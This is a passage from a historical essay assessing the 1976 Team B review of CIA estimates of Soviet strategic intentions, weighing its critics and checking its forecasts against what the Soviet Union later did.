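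Hart also claimed that the exercise had intimidated analysts with more balanced views. The December 1976 estimate is evidence against this claim, because the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from it and took a milder view, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Garthoff. The bureau doubted that Soviet leaders expected their strategic position to improve enough over the next ten years to substantially change their behaviour.

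Hart's argument about worst cases was stronger. Like Colby, he thought them useful but wanted the director of the CIA also to say what would probably happen, without trying to justify more spending or less. Caspar Weinberger, who had been Reagan's defence secretary, took the opposite view. *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993) quotes his reply when reporters asked him in 1993 about exaggerated Soviet threats: "You can't afford to be wrong." Spending money to guard against the worst case can be reasonable, but a president who mistakes it for the likely case cannot tell how much of that spending is a precaution against unlikely threats.

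Pipes called Hart's accusation "contemptible slander" and listed the high offices the accused had held, which proves nothing about their motives. His account of how the Senate report was written is a better reply. He says that Harold Ford, a recently retired CIA officer who later rejoined the agency, wrote the first draft and relied mainly on John Paisley, the CIA's liaison with Team B. The draft accused the panel of colluding with PFIAB and leaking to the press. Pipes, Nitze and Graham sent in rebuttals, and the committee removed the personal accusations from the public version. Hart's statement, which had accompanied the first draft, stayed in the published report. If Pipes is right, Hart was summarising accusations that the committee no longer endorsed.

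### Warnke and the membership

In a 1999 review of Cahn's book *Killing Detente*, Warnke argued that outsiders might be able to evaluate Soviet weapons, but that an "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives was never practical. The agencies also had very little hard evidence when they wrote about Soviet objectives, so his objection as stated applies to them too.

Warnke also complained that everyone on the panel had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". He had a personal reason to be harsh, because Nitze had questioned his honesty before the Senate in 1977. But the panel's outlook is not in dispute, since Team B's own report says that its members were chosen for their sombre views.

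The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that PFIAB's members took an active part in choosing the panel's members, but Pipes says he chose them himself. The CIA gave him a list made up mostly of military officers and defence scientists, from which he took only Vogt and Welch. He proposed nine other people, and the agency accepted seven. He says that he had never met a member of PFIAB, and that the CIA had already approached two other people to lead the panel. One declined, and Kissinger refused to release the other from his government job.

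If this is accurate, PFIAB and Pipes probably did not plan the result together. The panel was still one-sided, although Moynihan thought the job required a one-sided panel.

Pipes also recalls heated arguments over the section on Soviet objectives. For a while he expected to need separate majority and minority statements, but the members edited the text until they could all accept it. The arguments suggest that the members thought more independently than Warnke allowed. But because the report gave only the agreed text, its readers could not see where the members had disagreed. The official estimates did show dissent, though only in footnotes, which the panel's defenders criticised.

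### Corrections in one direction

Garthoff's main charge, in his CIA history, is that Team B wrongly "corrected" the official estimates on several important points, "always in the direction of enlarging the impression of danger and threat". Ordinary mistakes should sometimes understate the danger too. If each of the panel's ten papers on Soviet programmes had been equally likely to err either way, the chance of all ten overstating the danger would have been about one in a thousand.

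The panel had been asked to look for underestimates, so chance was never a likely explanation for the direction of its corrections, and that direction adds little evidence beyond the mandate itself. Defenders can also answer that if the official estimates were too low, honest corrections would all have raised them. Garthoff himself finds it hard to understand why the estimators of the 1960s did not expect Moscow to seek parity.

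However, the official estimates sometimes overstated the pace of Soviet weapons development. Garthoff notes that those of the late 1960s and early 1970s expected Soviet MIRVs too early. Team B recorded that the estimators of the 1960s had expected new medium-range missiles too soon, and it agreed with them that the missile defences the Soviets had already deployed were of limited use. So the panel did not suppress all the evidence against its case, but such findings had little effect on its conclusions.

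In its paper on the Backfire bomber, for example, the panel listed the reasons to think that the Soviets meant the aircraft for targets in Europe and China: they had few tankers, crews had practised little refuelling, and the training flights were short. It still concluded that the Soviets had probably designed the bomber to reach the United States as well. One of its arguments was that the Americans planned to use their own FB-111 against the Soviet Union, although that aircraft had a shorter range without refuelling than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire. This was a fair point about what a bomber can do, but using it to infer what Soviet commanders intended was mirror-imaging, the fault for which the panel most often criticised the CIA.

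Cahn adds the example of a mistranslated title. To show that Soviet military theory was offensive, Team B cited a treatise by the eighteenth-century field marshal Alexander Suvorov and translated its title as the "science of conquest". The Russian phrase means the science of winning, which every army studies. Pipes, a historian of Russia, was well placed to catch the error.

### The submarine detector that nobody had seen

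The panel's most criticised piece of reasoning is in its paper on anti-submarine research. American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack, as long as the Soviets could not find them. Navies usually find submarines by listening for them. Non-acoustic methods detect other traces, such as a small disturbance in the earth's magnetic field or a wake that reaches the surface.

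In their 1975 estimate, the agencies gave the Soviets little chance of detecting and tracking these submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B noted that the same estimate described a large and vigorous Soviet research effort and admitted that the agencies knew too little about its direction. It argued that destroying the submarines was among Moscow's highest priorities and that Soviet scientists had worked on the problem since the late 1950s. It added that they had made a major commitment to non-acoustic methods in the mid-1960s, and that spending had risen significantly over the previous decade. Given this effort, the panel wrote, the absence of a deployed system was "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more within a few years.

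In Cahn's summary, Team B took its failure to find a Soviet non-acoustic detection system as evidence that there could well be one. Garthoff says the panel found it ominous that American intelligence had no information about Soviet development of non-acoustic detection. His account is slightly unfair, because the panel cited a good deal of information about the research, though it had no sign of a working detector.

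Finding nothing is sometimes poor evidence that nothing is there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the Soviets have a working detector. If American intelligence would notice one nine times out of ten, finding nothing should reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. If it would notice only two times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Team B was therefore right that a weak search should not reassure anyone very much, but even a weak search that finds nothing lowers the chance.

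Silence is evidence that something exists only if silence is more likely when it exists than when it doesn't. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had suddenly stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, which had been a busy field, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. Team B had no such change to point to, since American intelligence could still see Soviet anti-submarine research going on. The simpler explanation for an expensive programme without a product is that the problem was hard, and the panel passed over that possibility.

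A claim becomes untestable when its supporters treat both finding evidence and failing to find it as support. Finding a Soviet detector would have confirmed the threat, but when analysts found none, the panel suggested that one might be hidden. Yet Team B also asked for scientists with no stake in the result to review all the evidence, much of which the Navy kept under strict control. Until then, it claimed to be certain only that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero". That was a reasonable position, and the reviewers could have estimated how likely American intelligence was to notice a working system.

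Cahn reports that the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found no such technology even on the horizon. The 1975 forecast was therefore right, though the estimators may have been more confident than their evidence justified.

Pipes used similar reasoning ten years later. Howard Stoertz, who had led the official side in 1976, wrote to *Commentary* that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. Pipes conceded that Soviet military writers now boasted less often of being able to win. He attributed the change largely to the publicity about Team B, which he said had shown Soviet leaders how much the boasts harmed their image. He had treated the boasts as evidence for his theory but did not treat their decline as evidence against it. He did offer one observable test, the continuing growth of Soviet nuclear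 forces.

### Politics in the official estimates

Team B suspected that the agencies' firm forecast about submarines might have been political, perhaps meant to protect the American submarine missile programme. It offered no proof, but its defenders fairly complain that critics treat the estimates as if they had been free of politics until 1976. Pipes says that from 1969 the Nixon White House pressed analysts to write only about hardware and to avoid what Kissinger called "talmudic" estimates. In his view, this suited détente, because analysts who could not openly discuss Soviet motives slipped in reassuring assumptions about them.

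Officials had plainly interfered with the estimates before Team B existed, but in the two best-documented cases they were trying to make the Soviet threat look larger. In June 1969, during the dispute over MIRVs on the SS-9, Kissinger asked Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, to clarify a draft that contradicted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird. A few months later, according to the CIA history, Laird objected through an aide to another passage, in which the estimators had written that even if the Soviets wanted superiority, they could not expect to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Helms deleted the passage, and the State Department put it back as a dissent.

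### The leaks and Bush's second thoughts

Sanders's 1983 book *Peddlers of Crisis* treated Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger as parts of one elite campaign to restore public support for a military policy of containment. A secret report could not restore that support by itself, so the leaks matter most to his version of the argument. Newspaper readers learned that outsiders had defeated the CIA, but they could not read either side's paper, and the agencies could not answer in detail without revealing secrets. Hart thought the leaks had unfairly discredited the earlier estimates. He wanted the director of the CIA to regularly release whatever was safe, so that public debate would not depend on selective disclosures.

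The defenders reply that nobody established who was responsible for the leaks, and Wallop dismissed as innuendo the suggestion that Team B had benefited from them. The first story, by William Beecher, appeared in the *Boston Globe* on 20 October 1976, while the panel was still at work. Cahn attributes it at least partly to a member of Team B, whom she does not name, who gave Beecher only his own recommendations. Pipes says he never found out who had talked to Beecher. The more famous *New York Times* story of 26 December was only partly a leak. Pipes says the reporter, David Binder, told him beforehand that he had already spoken to Bush and Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official. Lehman confirmed this and encouraged Pipes to talk as well, and Pipes gave Binder a hurried interview at an airport.

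Pipes kept the press clippings about Team B and found them almost uniformly hostile, so the publicity did not bring it an immediate victory. He also says that the controversy aroused public interest that helped the Committee's campaign, but this does not prove that anyone planned that effect. Cahn suggests that Ford's administration allowed the experiment in order to placate the right wing of his party in an election year. Bush's consent in the spring of 1976, when Reagan was challenging Ford in the primaries, fits this explanation. But PFIAB had made its proposal the previous August, and a secret study could have pleased only the few people who knew about it. The dates also make it unlikely that anyone designed the exercise to trap Carter, although some journalists and legislators supposed so.

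Critics often quote Bush as warning that an exercise of this kind "lends itself to manipulation" by people who want something other than an accurate estimate. The quotation is usually traced to a November 2004 article in the *Baltimore Sun* by Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst and a critic of the exercise. The article appeared almost 28 years after Bush left the agency and is a late and indirect source for his views. Pipes, who had his own interest in the matter, reports that Bush told Congress he strongly favoured competitive analysis and would recommend that his successor continue it. Bush could have held both opinions. The quotation describes a weakness in the procedure, not any exploitation of it by Pipes or PFIAB.

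## The case that outside review was sound but badly designed

Some critics of Team B accept that the agencies needed outside reviewers and object only to how officials organised this review. The majority of the Senate Intelligence Committee took this view in 1978, and the political scientists Richard Betts and Joshua Rovner have since argued for versions of it. The committee mainly blamed the procedure, while Betts mainly blames confusion about the question and Rovner the politics of an election year.

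### What the Senate committee recommended

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the estimates of Soviet strategic weapons back to 1959 and interviewed people from both teams, the agencies and PFIAB. The majority called outside review legitimate and found some of Team B's criticisms valid, but it thought the panel on Soviet objectives had drawn on "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and that officials had supervised it loosely. It also judged the discussion of Soviet objectives in the agencies' 1976 estimate too brief to be useful.

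The committee also faulted both sides for writing mainly about military hardware and paying little attention to world events that neither superpower controlled. Analysts often gave the most attention to the least likely Soviet action, a nuclear attack. Pipes's panel was unlikely to notice this, because its members had been arguing with the estimators about missiles for years.

The majority wanted outside critiques to continue, with "broadly representative" panels and stricter supervision. It wanted each estimate to include the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind competing interpretations, and to show where new findings had undermined earlier estimates. It proposed that a group of officials write the estimates together, instead of putting one National Intelligence Officer in charge of each subject. A separate staff would compare American and Soviet forces, which the NIEs were not designed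 to do.

The committee also held that "policymakers must define the questions, not the answers". The instructions to Pipes's panel came close to breaking this rule, since the panel's only task was to judge whether there was a good case for a greater threat.

### What the agencies' own reviewers found

Two internal studies support the view that the estimates needed correcting. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, describes one from February 1976, in which three current and former intelligence officers checked ten years of estimates. Analysts had usually worked out a new weapon's main features soon after the Soviets began testing it. They had foreseen Soviet difficulties with anti-submarine warfare, but had overestimated how fast missile defences would spread. Their worst failure was on the number of intercontinental missiles. The estimates of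 the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build a large force.

PFIAB's executive secretary, Lionel Olmer, thought the study so damning that it was hard to argue against doing something. George Carver, who supervised the estimates, told Bush that the same study refuted the charge of systematic underestimation. Carver was right that the errors ran in both directions, but the largest was about the weapons that most threatened American missile silos.

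The other study, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), is a draft that intelligence staff wrote two months after Team B finished. They complained that the panel's alternative view was "asserted, not documented", and found no good evidence that analysts had minimised the Soviet build-up to protect détente. But after reviewing the estimates since 1960, they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Soviet planners had considered a doctrine of assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. The agencies could have learned this from material they already had, but they put little effort into studying Soviet military writing in those years.

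The staff also looked at how several recent estimates compared American and Soviet strength, and found reasonable supporting analysis for only about half of the comparisons. The 1975 estimate, for example, stated that the Soviets would expect that most American alert bombers could survive attacks by submarine missiles for the next ten years, but gave no explicit support for this. These admissions carry some weight because the staff had no obvious reason to favor Team B. In a memorandum the CIA has released, an official who commented on the draft thought that any further study of Soviet objectives would probably have to include outside scholars.

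Rovner replies that the estimates already faced plenty of competition. The Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented openly, Colby had arranged debates between agencies, and PFIAB wrote its own alternative assessments. In one, from June 1975, it warned that all three parts of the American nuclear force might lose their credibility by 1977. Ford therefore had many alarming opinions in 1976 but no fair test of them.

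### Why two panels did better than the third

The panels on missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence had the same sponsors, rules and deadline as Pipes's panel, but the committee called their results the most rewarding of the exercise. According to Rovner, President Carter paid much attention to the outsiders' work only on air defence. Richard Lehman, the CIA official who later called Pipes's panel "a team of howling right-wingers", also thought the air-defence work useful. Anne Hessing Cahn suggests that Carter was interested because strong Soviet air defences helped him justify cancelling the B-1 bomber.

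The agencies at first disputed the accuracy panel's conclusions, but after 1976 they generally assumed that the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs would miss by about 400 metres on average, instead of 470. Against a buried silo, that change has about the same effect as making each warhead 1.6 times as powerful.

The time each panel had explains little of the difference in how well they did. The air-defence panel complained that it had more material than it could evaluate, yet it did well. Pipes's panel was more rushed mainly because it took on ten Soviet programmes and 14 years of old estimates.

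The committee's own explanation was that the membership of Pipes's panel was one-sided. This is plausible, but PFIAB helped choose all three panels, and Bush assured its chairman that their composition would "conform closely" to the board's suggestions. The board had also criticised the estimates on accuracy and air defence. By September 1976 the accuracy panel, too, was leaning towards a darker view, though it still had no data on the guidance systems of the two missiles that worried the board most. The committee's public report gives no evidence that the technical panels were better balanced.

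The questions differed more clearly. Engineers who disagree about a missile's accuracy can usually agree on what measurement would settle the matter, even if they don't have it, whereas historians who disagree about what the Politburo wants may not agree on what would count as evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Pipes's panel, too, had made some useful criticisms on technical points, but that its discussions of broader issues produced little give-and-take. The members, their opinions and the deadline were the same for the technical points and the broader issues, so the type of question probably mattered a good deal.

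Comparing the three panels cannot settle whether the design was at fault, because they differed in membership, question and evidence all at once. The agencies also sent junior analysts to face famous opponents in the debate on Soviet objectives. Separating the effects of these differences would have required at least a panel on Soviet objectives with mixed membership, working from the same evidence, and nobody convened one.

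The committee also judged the panels by how constructively the two sides argued, which is different from whether they reached the right answer. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared the American estimates with Soviet archival documents and found that the Americans had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. If so, the accuracy panel's civil and productive exchange with the agencies probably moved the estimate further from the truth.

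### Planning for war and wanting one

Betts offers a more specific explanation of why the meeting on Soviet objectives went badly. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of intent that the teams conflated. Strategic intent is how a state plans to fight if war comes, while political intent is what it wants to achieve, including whether it wants a war at all.

Soviet strategic intent was plainly offensive, and few on the official side denied it. But there were many more signs that Soviet leaders' political intent was to do almost anything to avoid a nuclear war. Pipes focused on the war plans, and the official analysts and Raymond Garthoff on the wish to avoid war. Each side had good evidence for its own point and thought it refuted the other's.

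The same confusion appears inside Team B. In September 1976, Graham and Vogt disagreed about whether the Soviets were preparing to fight a war or would rather avoid one, but they could both have been right. In the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Garthoff separates intentions, capabilities and military doctrine in a threat assessment. If the panel's instructions had also separated them, the two teams might have discovered early that they agreed about doctrine.

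Betts also argues that Pipes was wrong to compare Soviet operational doctrine with what American leaders said in public about mutual assured destruction. A fairer comparison would have put Soviet doctrine beside American war plans, which also included attacks on the other side's weapons, and Soviet speeches beside American ones. The two countries would probably have looked more alike.

Pipes could answer that the two kinds of intent affect each other. A government that wants to avoid war but plans to strike first once war seems unavoidable is dangerous in a crisis. A government that spends heavily on weapons for winning a nuclear war may also expect some political benefit from them. Betts's distinction removes a false disagreement, but it doesn't settle how boldly Soviet leaders would act if they thought they were ahead. The agencies were divided among themselves on that question in their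 January 1977 estimate.

Betts does not think anyone can keep estimates out of politics. An article published by the CIA notes his view that politicising a subject can simply mean bringing it into political debate, which is not necessarily bad. But he insists that policy preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments", a line Pherson and Pherson quote in their textbook on intelligence analysis. He has called Team B a case of "balanced politicization".

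### Rovner on indirect politicization

Rovner thinks Ford's White House was more to blame than that phrase implies. He defines politicization as an attempt to manipulate intelligence so that it reflects policy preferences. It is direct when leaders intervene to change particular conclusions, rewarding analysts who comply and threatening those who don't. The Nixon administration's pressure over the SS-9 missile in 1969 was direct. Politicization is indirect when leaders only signal which way they would like the estimates to move. Rovner classes Team B as indirect because the White House did not itself pressure the analysts, but let well-known hawks into the process and so created the expectation of a more alarming estimate.

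His main evidence is the timing. In late 1975, when Ford still supported détente in public and had no serious rival in his party, he let Colby put off PFIAB's proposal. Ronald Reagan then attacked détente in the Republican primaries and lost New Hampshire to Ford by only about one percentage point. In early March Ford told an interviewer that "we are going to forget the use of the word detente". He lost North Carolina on 23 March, and by mid-May Reagan led him by 468 committed delegates to 318. Bush approved the exercise on 26 May.

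A secret study could not win votes, but Rovner notes that the leading critics of détente knew about it. These critics, including Albert Wohlstetter, were supplying the arguments that Reagan used, so Ford had a reason to please them. This inference is reasonable, but Rovner cites no document in which Ford or Bush gives that motive, and he concedes that Bush's reasons are unclear. Bush had also replaced Colby as director by then, and Rovner cannot entirely rule out that change as a cause. William Hyland, the deputy national security adviser, had hoped the exercise would relieve the pressure on the CIA by letting it confront its critics, but he later called it "a case of self-inflicted damage".

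Rovner makes the stronger criticism that the White House failed to act. Carver had warned Bush in April that some PFIAB members wanted intelligence officers to stress the worst things the Soviets could do, to prompt American countermeasures. Even so, nobody insisted on a mixed panel or a strict supervisor, which Rovner calls politicization by "a sin of omission".

The term stretches his original definition, since neglect is not an attempt to manipulate. His theory also predicted direct pressure in 1976, and he explains its absence by suggesting that Ford privately still wanted arms control. Even so, he shows how a sponsor can bias a review without telling anyone what to write, by letting one party to a dispute choose the reviewers.

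### Later Team Bs

The best-designed successor to Team B was the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which Congress created in 1996 and Donald Rumsfeld chaired. Intelligence agencies had estimated in 1995 that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. Republican leaders had a say in six of the commission's nine appointments and Democratic leaders in three, and the members ranged from Paul Wolfowitz, formerly of Team B, to Richard Garwin, a physicist who supported arms control. In July 1998 they unanimously reported that North Korea or Iran could build such a missile within about five years of deciding to do so, perhaps with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which seemed to vindicate them, but it did not test a missile of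 clearly intercontinental range until 2017. The forecast is hard to judge because the five years began with a decision that outsiders might not see. Garwin later objected when supporters of a national missile defence cited the report as a reason to build one.

In 2002 the Pentagon did without independent reviewers. Staff working for Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defence for policy, re-examined the agencies' reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda and concluded that the two were much closer than the CIA believed. They presented this to Rumsfeld, by then defence secretary, and to the director of the CIA in August, and to White House officials in September. The White House version included a slide, not shown to the CIA's director, that criticised the agencies' methods. In 2007 the Defense Department's inspector general called the work inappropriate, though not illegal, because it gave policymakers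 conclusions that contradicted the agencies' consensus without making the disagreement clear. Feith answered that his staff had been criticising intelligence, as policymakers should. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, blamed hardliners who would not accept the "unbiased and balanced judgments" of professionals. But in their October 2002 estimate the professionals wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and a good outside review might have caught the mistake.

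In 2010 the Center for Security Policy, a private group led by Frank Gaffney, used the Team B name without a government sponsor. It published *Shariah: The Threat to America*, a 370-page book by 19 people who called themselves "Team B II". They included James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA who had also served on Rumsfeld's commission. The subtitle was "An Exercise in Competitive Analysis", but no Team A took part, and nobody had given the 19 secret evidence or set them a question. *Shariah* argued that Islamic law obliges all Muslims to work for the conquest of the West, and it dismissed peaceful interpretations of Islam as deception. This made its thesis almost impossible to refute, because it counted both hostile and friendly statements by Muslims as support.

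### Balance and consensus

The sponsor of a review, whether of an intelligence estimate or a new AI model, can ask if the official judgment is too high, too low or about right, and leave the reviewers free to endorse it. The sponsor can pick reviewers who disagree with each other as well as with the officials, and print their disagreements. The same volume can include the officials' reply, so that a leak of one side's case does less damage. Reviewers can say in advance what evidence would prove them wrong, and someone can check a few years later. Pipes's panel met none of these conditions in full. The rules let the two sides comment on each other's work, but the official comments were still unfinished in January 1977.

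Senator Wallop's warning about machinery for producing consensus applies to balanced panels too. A 1976 panel with both Paul Nitze and Paul Warnke on it might have spent twelve weeks negotiating wording that both could sign, and that wording would have told the president very little. The majority's proposal that a group write the estimates together also resembled the board Colby had abolished, which critics had accused of smoothing over disputes.

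One answer is to give two teams opposite instructions, much as PFIAB's chairman had suggested in 1975. This produces sharp arguments, but it gives a weak case the same standing as a strong one and does not tell the president how likely either is to be right. Rumsfeld's commission is some evidence that a mixed panel can still reject an official consensus, since its members differed widely in politics but agreed that the agencies were too relaxed. But they were mainly judging how quickly a country could build a missile, and they would have found it much harder to agree on what its leaders meant to do with one.

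## What Team B predicted and what the Soviet Union did

Team B wrote mainly about what Soviet leaders wanted, but its ten papers on Soviet programmes also made claims about weapons, money and civil defence that people can now check. Only a few of these claims were forecasts with a number and a date. The table compares Team B's main claims with the official estimates of the time and with what happened.

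| Subject | Team B, December 1976 | Official estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | Mainly for targets in Europe and China | 235 in 1984 |
| Mobile missiles | The SS-16 will "continue apace", and the Soviets will keep the option of converting SS-20s to intercontinental range | The SS-16 will probably go only into silos if there is a SALT II treaty | The Soviets gave up the SS-16 and never converted the SS-20 |
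| Civil defence | The Soviets want to hold casualties below 10 million and will probably reach an acceptable level | Shelters and evacuation cannot prevent "massive casualties" | No war tested it; a Soviet exercise in 1972 assumed 80 million dead |
| Directed-energy weapons | The Soviets are far ahead in research and expect success sooner than Americans do | Research on missile defence is largely a hedge | None in service against missiles or satellites by 1991 |
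| Economy | A "large and expanding GNP" will not limit strategic forces | Civilian needs limit them | Growth slowed, and weapons purchases hardly rose after 1976 |
| Time of greatest danger | Possibly 1980 to 1983 | New missiles could threaten Minuteman silos in the early 1980s | Soviet missiles were much less accurate than either side thought |
| Risk-taking | It will increase with Soviet strength | No firm answer | Invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but not of Poland in 1980–81 |

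### Bombers, missiles and shelters

Team B's most specific and most plainly wrong forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had just over 20 in 1976, so reaching 500 would have required building about 65 a year. The journalist Fareed Zakaria later pointed out that the Soviets had 235 in 1984, which implies about 30 a year. Brezhnev promised in 1979, alongside SALT II, to build no more than 30 a year, but that was already the existing rate, so the promise doesn't explain why production had not risen before then.

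Team B also used its predicted number of Backfires to argue about Soviet intentions. The Soviets were building a smaller strike aircraft, the Fencer, that could easily reach most of the important targets in NATO countries. Team B reasoned that so many Fencers and Backfires would be more than the Soviets needed for Europe and China, which suggested that they meant some of the Backfires for the United States. The Soviets ended up with fewer than half the Backfires Team B expected, which removes most of that surplus.

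On mobile missiles, Team B judged Soviet plans better than the official estimators did. The estimators expected the SS-16 to replace about 60 older missiles in silos, and thought Moscow would probably drop the mobile version if the two countries signed SALT II. In the mid-1970s the Soviets planned to deploy about 260 mobile SS-16s by 1985, according to archival documents Podvig studied. But they were dissatisfied with the missile, which typically missed by about a kilometre, and agreed during the SALT II talks to eliminate it. The estimators were therefore right about the outcome, and right that it would depend on a treaty. The Soviets never gave their SS-20s a third stage, and destroyed them under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

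Team B had expected arms agreements to restrain Moscow only where they did not interfere with its goals. SALT II barred both countries from adding warheads to existing missiles. Before the treaty, Soviet planners had considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with as many as 18. Podvig treats the ban as a success for arms control, though he suspects that the Soviets might have abandoned those versions as impractical even without the ban.

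The civil-defence claim is harder to judge because no nuclear war tested it. Team B took the Soviet goal from a 1969 manual, which stated that protective measures could cut losses to between 5 and 8 per cent of the urban population. About 136 million people lived in Soviet towns and cities in 1970, so losses would have been roughly 7 to 11 million people. The panel added that analyses by the US Strategic Air Command supported the figure. It also complained, with some justice, that the official view that civil defence would fail did not seem to be based on any serious study.

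Soviet leaders had heard a much higher figure in 1972, when they took part in a command exercise in which an American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when officers asked him to press a launch button, and that he asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, published the story. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, since a surprise attack would leave no time to evacuate cities, and the Soviets put more effort into shelters after 1972. But a leader who had sat through that briefing was unlikely to trust the manual's figure of ten million.

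Team B's paper on missile defence described Soviet research on lasers and particle beams as "of a magnitude that it is difficult to overestimate". The panel admitted that Americans did not fully understand the technology, but it inferred from the expense of the research that the Soviets expected results fairly soon. It had used similar reasoning about another costly Soviet programme, inferring that the Soviets might already be able to find American submarines. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had no beam weapon in service against missiles or satellites.

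The prediction that Soviet leaders would take more risks as they grew stronger has a mixed record. They invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but they did not send troops into Poland a year later, when the Solidarity trade union was challenging communist rule there. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, quotes the view that in 1980–81 Brezhnev and his colleagues privately gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine, their claimed right to intervene wherever a communist government was in danger. Poland mattered far more to Soviet security than Afghanistan did, so their restraint there counts against Team B's prediction.

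### The cost of Soviet weapons

Until the mid-1970s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 6 to 8 per cent of its gross national product (GNP) on its military, about the same share as the United States or lower. The CIA could not rely on the published Soviet budget, so its analysts counted weapons, troops and bases, estimated what each cost in roubles and added up the results. Then a person who had examined the actual military budget for 1970 reported a total twice as high as the American figure, and other evidence also suggested that spending was higher. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its spending estimate and raised the share to between 11 and 13 per cent, although Soviet forces were no larger than before.

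The analysts had counted the weapons correctly but priced them too low. Suppose they had valued a tank at 100,000 roubles and it really cost 200,000. A thousand new tanks would then take twice as much from the economy as they had estimated, but the army would still have a thousand tanks. The revision showed that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had thought.

Team B called the old figures a gross underestimate and reasonably took the new ones as further proof that the military had first claim on Soviet resources. The panel did not discuss whether a country with twice the military burden previously estimated would find it harder to keep increasing it. If military spending starts at 12 per cent of GNP and grows by 4.5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 2 per cent, it will exceed 15 per cent of GNP after ten years.

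The panel had a stronger case against the estimators' treatment of economic limits. Since 1962 the estimators had regularly stated that civilian needs restrained Soviet strategic forces, but Team B found no documents to support this. The documented disputes were between branches of the armed forces. In 1967 the estimators had said that missile defence could be the most expensive of Moscow's future military programmes. After the ABM Treaty spared Moscow that expense, they never asked whether the savings would go to other weapons.

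Team B concluded in 1976 that the civilian economy was unlikely to constrain Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future. Soviet GNP was then "large and expanding", as Team B wrote, but its growth was already slowing. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976. Total defence spending had risen by about 2 per cent a year, not the 4 or 5 per cent the agency had previously reported. Trachtenberg also cites evidence that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

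A flat budget can still pay for many weapons if it starts high enough. According to Podvig's figures, the Soviets first deployed missiles with MIRVs in 1974, and by 1978–79 they had almost 500 missiles with multiple warheads, carrying more than 3,000 warheads in total. The slowdown in purchases also does not prove that the money went to civilian uses. Team B had allowed that technical problems or limits on production might hold back Soviet forces, and these may explain part of the slowdown. But the panel gave its readers no reason to expect a slowdown, and the CIA took about seven years to notice it.

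### How many missile silos would have survived

The fear that Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force depended on their accuracy. Engineers measure this by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance, the lethal radius, which is larger for powerful warheads and smaller for well-protected silos. If R is the lethal radius, the chance that one warhead destroys its silo is

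1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius (R) equals the CEP, a warhead has a one in two chance of destroying a silo. Suppose the lethal radius is 400 metres and the CEP is 250 metres. R/CEP is then 1.6 and its square is 2.56, which gives a chance of 83 per cent. Some missiles fail before they arrive. If 80 per cent work, the chance falls to 66 per cent, and a silo has a 34 per cent chance of surviving one warhead. Its chance of surviving two is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 11 per cent, so an attack with two warheads per silo leaves about 113 of 1,000 silos. With a CEP of 400 metres, the same attack leaves 360.

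These results are illustrative, because they assume a single lethal radius and treat the two warheads as independent. The next table keeps these assumptions and adds the accuracies Podvig found in Soviet documents, along with the American estimates. The improved missiles are the versions the Soviets began testing in 1977 and deploying in 1979.

| CEP | Source of the figure | Chance that one warhead destroys its silo, allowing for failures | Silos left out of 1,000 |
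|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | American estimate for the improved missiles, upper end | 72% | 79 |
| 250 m | Example above | 66% | 113 |
| 280 m | American estimate for the improved missiles, lower end | 61% | 156 |
| 370 m | Soviet figure for the improved SS-18 | 44% | 309 |
| 400 m | Example above | 40% | 360 |
| 700 m | Soviet figure for the first SS-18 with MIRVs | 16% | 702 |

Soviet planners put the CEP of their first generation of missiles with MIRVs at 650 to 700 metres, whereas American intelligence assumed 400 metres after the outside panel on accuracy reported. The Soviets did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and did not deploy them until 1988. In 1985 American intelligence partly corrected its error by revising its figure for the SS-19 from about 220 to about 390 metres. On the assumptions in the table, that change alone raises the number of surviving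 silos from 79 to about 343.

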